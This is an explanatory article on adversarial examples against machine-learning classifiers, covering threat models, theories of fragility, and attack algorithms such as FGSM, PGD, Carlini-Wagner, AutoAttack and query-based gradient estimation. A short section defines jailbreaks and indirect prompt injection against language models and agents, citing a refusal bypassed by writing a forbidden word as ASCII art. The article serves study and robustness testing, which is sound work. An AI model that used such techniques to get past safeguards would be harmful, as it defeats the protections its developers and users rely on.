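# Adversarial examples and adversarial testing of AI systems

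## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err, while a person would still judge it as before. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint image of a gibbon.

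An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, and the change of 0.007 is about the size of the smallest bit after GoogLeNet converts the file to its own scale. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* points out that the change does not alter the 8-bit version of the picture, and that the researchers fed the more precise numbers directly into the network. An attacker who had to submit an ordinary image file would have needed a slightly larger change.

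### Classifiers, loss and the size of a change

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a dataset used throughout this research, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Colour images have three values per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A last step often rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these are the "confidence" percentages above. A high percentage means that one score is far above the others, but the answer can still be wrong.

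In a neural network, layers of simple units compute this function. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) explains that each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up with a constant, applies a simple non-linear function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written θ. Training sets them using a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the scores for image x fit its correct label y badly. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if a parameter moved slightly, for each parameter. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many times.

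An attacker can apply the same calculation to the image. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the network's answer worse.

The attacker also needs a limit on how much the image can change, since otherwise they could get the answer "gibbon" by sending in a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers set the limit with a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two changes can be close in size under one norm and far apart under the other. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST digit white is a change of size 1 in both norms. Moving all 784 pixels by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 0.88, nearly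 as much, but an L-infinity size of only 0.03.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed. A common choice for colour images is an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every value in the picture go up or down independently by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

Once the budget ε is set, the attack is an optimisation problem. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and looks for the changed image x′ that maximises L(θ, x′, y) while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and minimises L(θ, x′, t) under the same limits, the form given in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The panda attack was untargeted. Its formula increases the loss on the correct label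 and includes no target label, so the attacker did not choose "gibbon".

Limiting the norm of a change to an input is only a stand-in for requiring that a person's judgement stay the same. Some attacks meet that requirement with changes that exceed any such limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that stop a classifier from recognising a road sign. Anyone can see the stickers, but a driver would still read the sign correctly.

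### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless the reader knows which attack. A threat model defines the attack by what the attacker wants, knows, and can change.

The main division by attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when an attacker knows the design of a network but not its parameters. Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for a commercial service, but researchers still study the white-box case because, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, the aim is to test a system against worst-case adversaries.

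Even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the model. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to papers that claim to break a model with no knowledge of it. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures to train a substitute. Biggio and Roli also warn that "targeted" has two meanings. In older security writing, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular user or set of inputs, whatever error results. In work on neural networks, and in this report, it means that the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives.

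What the attacker can change depends on the application. With images, the attacker can usually change every pixel, within the budget. A malicious program must still run after the changes, and a spam email must still be readable. Real attackers also don't need gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

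The usual measure of success for a defence is robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It can be far below ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a type of network that misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary MNIST test digits. When they changed the digits within an L-infinity budget of 0.25, that type of network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget is large, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 10.6%. Any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is likewise an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

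Testing at a single budget can also be misleading. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting how accuracy changes as attacks get stronger, because the classifier that does best on clean data may lose accuracy fastest.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were making adversarial examples before the term existed. Early filters that had learned from examples worked well until senders began to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game between a filter and an adversary. Each change to a message carries a penalty for the adversary, and getting the message past the filter brings a gain. The adversary's best move is the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that flips the filter's verdict, or no change if that penalty exceeds the gain. For instance, a spammer will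 not garble an email so badly that it no longer helps to sell the product. The penalty limits changes to a message much as the perturbation budget limits changes to an image.

Biggio and Roli date the field from this paper and complain that many later authors start it in 2014 with deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace it further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

The early results concerned linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word or feature and compare the total with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended the attack to non-linear models by following the gradient of the classifier's score. The main test used detectors that identify malicious PDF files from counts of the keywords inside them. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker in the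 test could only add keywords. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker knew neither the detector's parameters nor its training data and had to practise on a substitute trained on just 100 files.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score was almost flat around many of the malicious files, which left the gradient attack with no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that made each file more like legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often. Later defences would also appear strong because of a weakness in the attack used to test them.

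In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in the deep networks that had just become the best image classifiers, and gave adversarial examples their name. Biggio and colleagues had limited the size of the change and moved the classifier's score as far as they could within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r, measured in the L2 norm, for which the classifier's output f(x + r) is l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search, which found a barely visible change for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one randomly chosen set of images, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

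They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often misleads another, a property known as transfer. Some examples transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Examples made for a small digit-recognition network fooled a larger one 6.6% of the time, while examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Transfer was far from complete, but it showed that the errors were not just an accident of one training run and that keeping a model secret would not fully protect it.

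### Noise, ordinary mistakes and poisoned data

An adversarial change fools a network because of its direction, and a random change almost never points in such a direction. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a network that classifies digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel produced errors on 100% of the images, while random noise of size 0.1, about one and a half times as large, produced none. When they raised the noise to 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

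Every classifier gets some unaltered images wrong, often ones that are blurred or ambiguous. An adversarial example differs from these ordinary mistakes because it normally starts from an input that the model classifies correctly. The term also doesn't cover what KDnuggets calls "rubbish class" examples, which are meaningless images that a network assigns to some class with high confidence when it should assign them to none.

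Trusov and colleagues think that the distinction between adversarial examples and ordinary errors can be overstated, and that "attack" is a misleading word. These changes don't fool people, so a function that gives the right answers exists. They argue that a network that hasn't learned this function has been trained badly or too little, and that the adversarial example only reveals this. This is a reasonable account of where the fault lies, but it matters less to anyone running a spam filter or malware detector, who has to deal with people looking for the fault on purpose.

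An adversarial example changes an input to a model after training, without changing the model, which security researchers call evasion. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training itself, most often by inserting bad data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the SpamBayes filter's training messages could make it useless. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes the backdoor attack, which combines evasion and poisoning. The attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, and the finished model errs only on inputs that contain it.

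### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots are the most familiar use. An agent is a system that acts on its own towards a goal someone has set, such as by browsing the web or running commands on a computer. Agents today are usually built around a language model. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with serious crimes, and a reply that does so is called a refusal.

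A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection means planting instructions in an input to override the task the model was given. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that an agent reads while working, and in that case the victim may be the user.

Neither has to be small or hidden, and pixel norms don't apply to text. But as with images, the model's response differs from a person's judgement. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the word appeared as a picture made of typed characters, even though the two requests mean the same thing to a human reader.

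Studies of such attacks usually report an attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which at least one attempt works. For example, if an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by target. Many of these figures come from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures so that its developers can fix them.

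## Why many tiny changes add up

If an attacker slightly changes thousands of pixel values in an image, and every change pushes a classifier's score in the same direction, the effects add up to a large shift. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier.

Take CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, which makes n = 3,072 colour values. Suppose that a linear classifier separates cats from aeroplanes with the score

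s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

that it answers "cat" when s is positive, and that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The attacker may move each value by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.031 × 0.05, or about 0.0016, off the score, and 3,072 of them take off about 4.8. If the score was 2.4, which the usual rescaling turns into 92% confidence in "cat", it falls to −2.4, which means 92% confidence in "aeroplane".

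Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, about half the changes raise the score and the rest lower it. The sum of n such terms, each of size a, has an average of zero and a variance of na², so its typical size is a√n. Here that is about 0.09, which moves the confidence by less than one percentage point. The worst case is na, which is √n times the typical random sum, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

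The factor reaches √n only when all the weights have the same absolute value. In general, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. A classifier that relied on a single colour value would have a factor of 1, however many values the image had.

### Why random noise misses the problem

A tester who adds random noise to images will almost never find the worst case. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, the chance that coin tosses produce even half the worst-case shift in the example is at most e^(−n/8), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷.

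Szegedy and colleagues had seen this gap in experiments, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) gave an early theoretical explanation. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calculated an upper limit on how often random noise changes the label. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near an image and lies at an L2 distance r from it. A random point within a larger distance δ of the image then falls on the wrong side with probability at most ½(1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2). For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

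They also tested small networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of those images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the attack. At least one caused an error on only 2.6% of the images, but with noise up to ten times as large, this rose to 41%. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack made a standard network misclassify 94% of images, while noise up to ten times as large caused errors on 2.5% of those.

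These experiments confirm the gap between noise and attacks, but the error rates under noise are far higher than the formula allows. Either real boundaries bend within that distance, or the attack failed to find the smallest perturbations. Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility to attacks and greatly reduced their accuracy. Sutton and colleagues found that the gap disappears when typical images lie almost on the boundary, because noise then easily causes errors. A modest margin makes a classifier look stable in noise tests even though it remains vulnerable to attacks.

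### From linear classifiers to networks

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost as if it were. For a small change η to the image,

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The gradient ∇ₓL now takes the place of the weights. Under this linear approximation, the worst change within an L-infinity budget moves every value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is the fast gradient sign method. Many networks use units that output zero when their total is negative and pass the total on unchanged otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, but the region may be smaller than the budget, so experiments must test whether the approximation holds far enough. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single such step often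 changes a deep network's answer, and they concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

### The boundary-tilting objection

This argument seems to imply that images with more pixels are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that it leaves out the score that the attacker has to overcome. That score and the shift that the attacker can cause both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution.

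In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using the original 28 by 28 images, and another used the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolating between pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

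The result depends on what the extra pixels contain. Interpolated pixels repeat information already in the image, so their contributions to the score reinforce each other and the score grows in proportion to n. If the contributions partly cancelled, as random ones do, the score would grow only in proportion to √n, and the attacker's shift would overtake it.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem with no adversarial examples. Their images had 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Following its gradient turns the right half grey and then the opposite colour, so the label changes only when a person would change it too. High dimension is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Tanay argues in *Adversarial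 Examples, Explained* that it is not necessary either, and draws a two-dimensional case in which a straight boundary separates two classes correctly but runs close to both.

On this account, a classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle of its boundary. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary halfway between the average images of two classes is tilted along a direction in which the images hardly vary, nearly every image stays on the correct side, so accuracy barely changes. But the boundary now runs close to all of them, and a small step in that direction crosses it. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the images but brings the boundary about six times closer to them.

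A linear classifier tilts in this way when it overfits, fitting its last few training examples with directions that carry little real information. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits the tilt. The perturbation that fools the digit classifier is barely visible when the penalty is weak, but when it is strong the perturbation is obvious and looks like the average of one digit minus the average of the other. Tanay concedes that this picture is too simple for deep networks, whose boundaries are highly convoluted. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that the boundaries of deep networks tilt too, and that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

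Experiments with real photographs suggest that resolution does matter. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels and trained 192 networks on them. They measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, which fell as resolution rose. One classifier recognised vegetable seeds using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. The typical change needed to fool it fell from about a third of one 8-bit step per colour value at the smallest size to about a tenth at the largest. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a larger network input cannot explain this drop. The extra pixels in a real photograph, unlike interpolated ones, add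 fine detail. This may give a boundary more directions in which to tilt, but the experiment did not test this.

### Geometry that would defeat any classifier

Some theorists have argued that the problem lies in high-dimensional space itself. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for a sphere. For a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one seven-millionth of the surface lies within 0.1 of any chosen half.

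Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained a network on points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere each point came from. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

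"Adversarial Spheres" studies models that classify points on two concentric spheres, and proves that for any such model the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, which has radius 1, that distance is at most about z/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate gives a z of 2.33 and a distance of about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. The networks trained for the paper came close to this limit.

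The limit does not apply to a model that makes no errors, and such models exist for this task. A simpler network, designed for the spheres, reached a perfect solution when Gilmer and colleagues gave it unlimited training data. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but it had adversarial examples, and most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. When they started it at a perfect solution, training improved the average loss but introduced adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

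Shafahi and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion, which covers even a classifier that is never wrong on ordinary images. Their theorem concerns images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which lie in an n-dimensional cube. It assumes that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U, and that the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of the cube. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

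1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly through the cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability above 99%. For CIFAR-10-sized images, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

Natural images are not spread evenly, however. Nearly every point in the cube looks like static, and photographs of any one class occupy a tiny part of it, which makes U enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part by fitting boxes around the images of each class. For vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box had a volume of about e^(−0.8n) on average. With a correspondingly large U, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change a typical colour value by about half of its full range, whereas real attacks need about a hundredth or less. The researchers generated most of their images by altering a few hundred originals per class, which may make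 the classes look smaller than they are, but the estimate would have to be very far off for the guarantee to cover changes as small as those in real attacks. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues build on work by Pal and colleagues, who proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is packed into such a small volume. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. The seed and food photographs meet the volume condition, but nobody has a practical way to check in general whether natural image classes are far enough apart.

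The regions that a network assigns to each label may fill nearly all of the space of possible images, even if photographs fill little of it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. They also started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was over 90% confident in a chosen class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. In their simplified model, each dimension that a region lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image, so a region that lacks only a few is close to nearly any image.

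Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions also had higher robust accuracy, though even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than natural images. The correlation does not show which causes which. Starting from random noise may also inflate the number of dimensions measured. For CLIP, the region for a string of meaningless letters had about as many dimensions as the regions for real descriptions.

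### Fragile networks that training selects

Only the concentration theorems among these accounts imply that every classifier they cover must be fragile, and only when the data are spread widely enough. A robust classifier can exist under the boundary tilting account, which raises the question of why training does not find it.

Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the same training data. Gradient descent tends towards some of them even though the loss function does not explicitly favour them, a tendency known as implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that, for certain data, this bias leads two-layer networks to fragile solutions even though a robust network exists. *The double-edged sword of implicit bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clustered data. The trained network classifies new points well, but a change much smaller than the distance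 between clusters can fool it.

The cause is again a sum of many small effects. Suppose there are k clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other. A robust network could respond only to the nearest centre, but the trained network's score adds up responses to all k. An attacker takes a step of length t/√k along each direction, away from the centres of the correct class and towards those of the other. The combined step has length only t, but it changes the score by √k times t. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* that these proofs need the centres to be nearly at right angles, which restricts the data they cover.

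Gradient descent can favour fragile networks even though, with the usual loss, it also tends to maximise a margin. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) argues that maximising the margin ought to make networks robust. In a linear classifier, a larger margin does mean a larger distance between the boundary and the nearest training point. But in a deeper network, gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the size of the parameters, and the boundary can still run close to the data.

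*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, 2026), a later version of that work, attributes part of the vulnerability to unfinished training. The data provide little signal in directions where they hardly vary, so the parameters converge slowly there. Longer training, or an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss, made networks significantly more robust without any adversarial examples in the training data.

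The weakness may exist before training, and ordinary training may fail to remove it. Daniely and Shacham (2020) and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of roughly the input's length divided by √n. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies the same question for convolutional networks, a common design for images.

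In February, the University of Iowa (2026) announced that Gao and colleagues, who work there, had shown that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" with high-dimensional data. They reject the gap between random and worst-case noise as an explanation, because an ideal classifier has the same gap. Instead, they compare the worst case for a network with the worst case for the ideal classifier.

The simplest example from Gao and colleagues has n random points in n dimensions, each with its own label. With 3,072 dimensions, the points are about 78 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point can tolerate a change of about 39. A linear network that outputs exactly 1 for a point's own label and 0 for all the others tolerates much less. To output 0 for the other 3,071 points, a label's score can depend only on the one direction perpendicular to all of them. The labeled point typically has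 a component of about 1 in that direction, although its full length is about 55, and an attacker only needs to change that component. The network's tolerance stays roughly constant as n grows, so it is about 1/√n of the nearest-point classifier's. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

The theory worked well for small linear networks with 12 inputs, where it predicted an average tolerance of 33% of the ideal and the measured figure was 36%. The ImageNet test is weak evidence about deep networks in general, because it used only four photographs of one breed of dog, and for one of them the measured value was more than twice the prediction. An earlier paper from the same group, *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), called fragility an "unavoidable consequence" of compression, but the example with random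 points does not show that it is unavoidable. Picking the nearest point is a linear rule, because the squared length of the input cancels out when one compares its squared distances to two points. A linear network could therefore be robust on the same data if it were not trained to output exactly 0 and 1.

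## How attackers find the perturbation

An attacker with a fixed budget ε wants the change that raises the loss most. For a linear classifier, the attacker can calculate this change directly, as in the cat and aeroplane example. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and no known method reliably finds the highest one in a large network, so an attack may stop at a lower one. A failed attack therefore does not prove that the network is robust at that image, because the search may have been poor.

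### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss on the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

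In a deep network, the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at the far end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For an L-infinity budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.

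In a simple example, PGD attacks an image with two pixels, both at 0.50, using a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.08. Changing the pixels by a and b raises the loss by 10a + 4b − 60ab, so the gradient is (10 − 60b, 4 − 60a), which is (10, 4) at the start. Both entries are positive, so the first step raises both pixels to 0.58. The gradient there is (5.2, −0.8), so the second step raises the first pixel to 0.66 and lowers the second to 0.50. The projection clips 0.66 to 0.60, which leaves the image at (0.60, 0.50) and the loss 1.0 higher than at the start. The fast gradient sign method would move directly to (0.60, 0.60), where the rise is only 0.8. Two more PGD steps reach (0.60, 0.40), where the rise is 1.2, the most that this budget allows.

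PGD can also stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest, so attackers often run it from several random starting points within the budget and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far from each other, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses the loss gradient would find much higher peaks. Later work found networks on which PGD fails badly because the gradient barely indicates which direction raises the loss.

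### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, but with a more effective search. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Z(x′) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network computes before rescaling them into confidences. With κ at zero, f measures how far label t's score is below the highest other score. If t has a score of 3 and the highest other score is 8, f is 5. Once t's score is at least as high as every other score, f is zero and the search can only improve by shrinking the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's score exceeds the highest other score by κ.

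The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the search puts too much weight on reaching the target label and makes an unnecessarily large change. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search. In their comparison of versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value. They also wrote every pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which keeps the values between 0 and 1 without clipping.

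Using logits instead of confidences made a large difference. When a network gives one class a confidence near 1, a small change to the image hardly affects the confidences. For one loss based on confidences, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

This also explains how the attack defeated defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened confidences of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) explain in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that distillation had made the logits so large that the confidences came out as almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of the usual loss therefore vanished,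 although the adversarial examples were still there. Hiding the gradient in this way is a form of gradient masking.

Carlini and Wagner also rounded their images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. When rounding undid an attack, they adjusted pixel values one at a time until the attack worked again. In one case, they changed the classification of an image by Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

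### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had published many defences that looked strong against PGD but failed against better attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's fixed step size, the usual loss function, and testing with only one kind of attack. They combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which counts a defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

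Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses the usual loss. The other uses a new loss based on the logits z:

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

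where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of this loss against nine wrong labels. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, so a network cannot hide its gradient just by having large logits. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that works. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

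The choice of loss can determine how far an attack lowers a network's accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 81.3%, the version of PGD with the usual loss lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, because the network's logits were so large that the gradient of that loss was zero for almost every pixel value. The version with the new loss lowered accuracy to 41.2%. On another network, with an ordinary accuracy of 79.3%, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.4%.

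Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that use no randomness. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it has no settings to tune, so a defender cannot weaken it by accident and results from different laboratories are comparable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it and by 2022 covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, because an attack designed for one defence can do better than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommend their AutoAttack test as a minimum.

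Claims about new attacks need the same caution as claims about defences. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that papers typically compare a new attack with older ones that were run with different settings and different numbers of calls to the network. They built a benchmark that compares gradient attacks under the same conditions.

### Attacks through queries

An attacker who can only send images to a network and read its scores can estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to change one pixel value at a time and measure how the scores change. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values, so testing each value in both directions would take over half a million queries for one gradient. *ZOO* (2017) needed fewer queries per update because it changed some pixel values after only a few measurements instead of estimating the full gradient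 first.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once in random directions. For each random direction u, the attacker asks for the target label's score at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference shows how much the score rises along u. The attacker multiplies each direction by its difference and averages the results:

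g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

This average g replaces the gradient in PGD. It is noisy, but estimating it takes far fewer queries than measuring every pixel separately.

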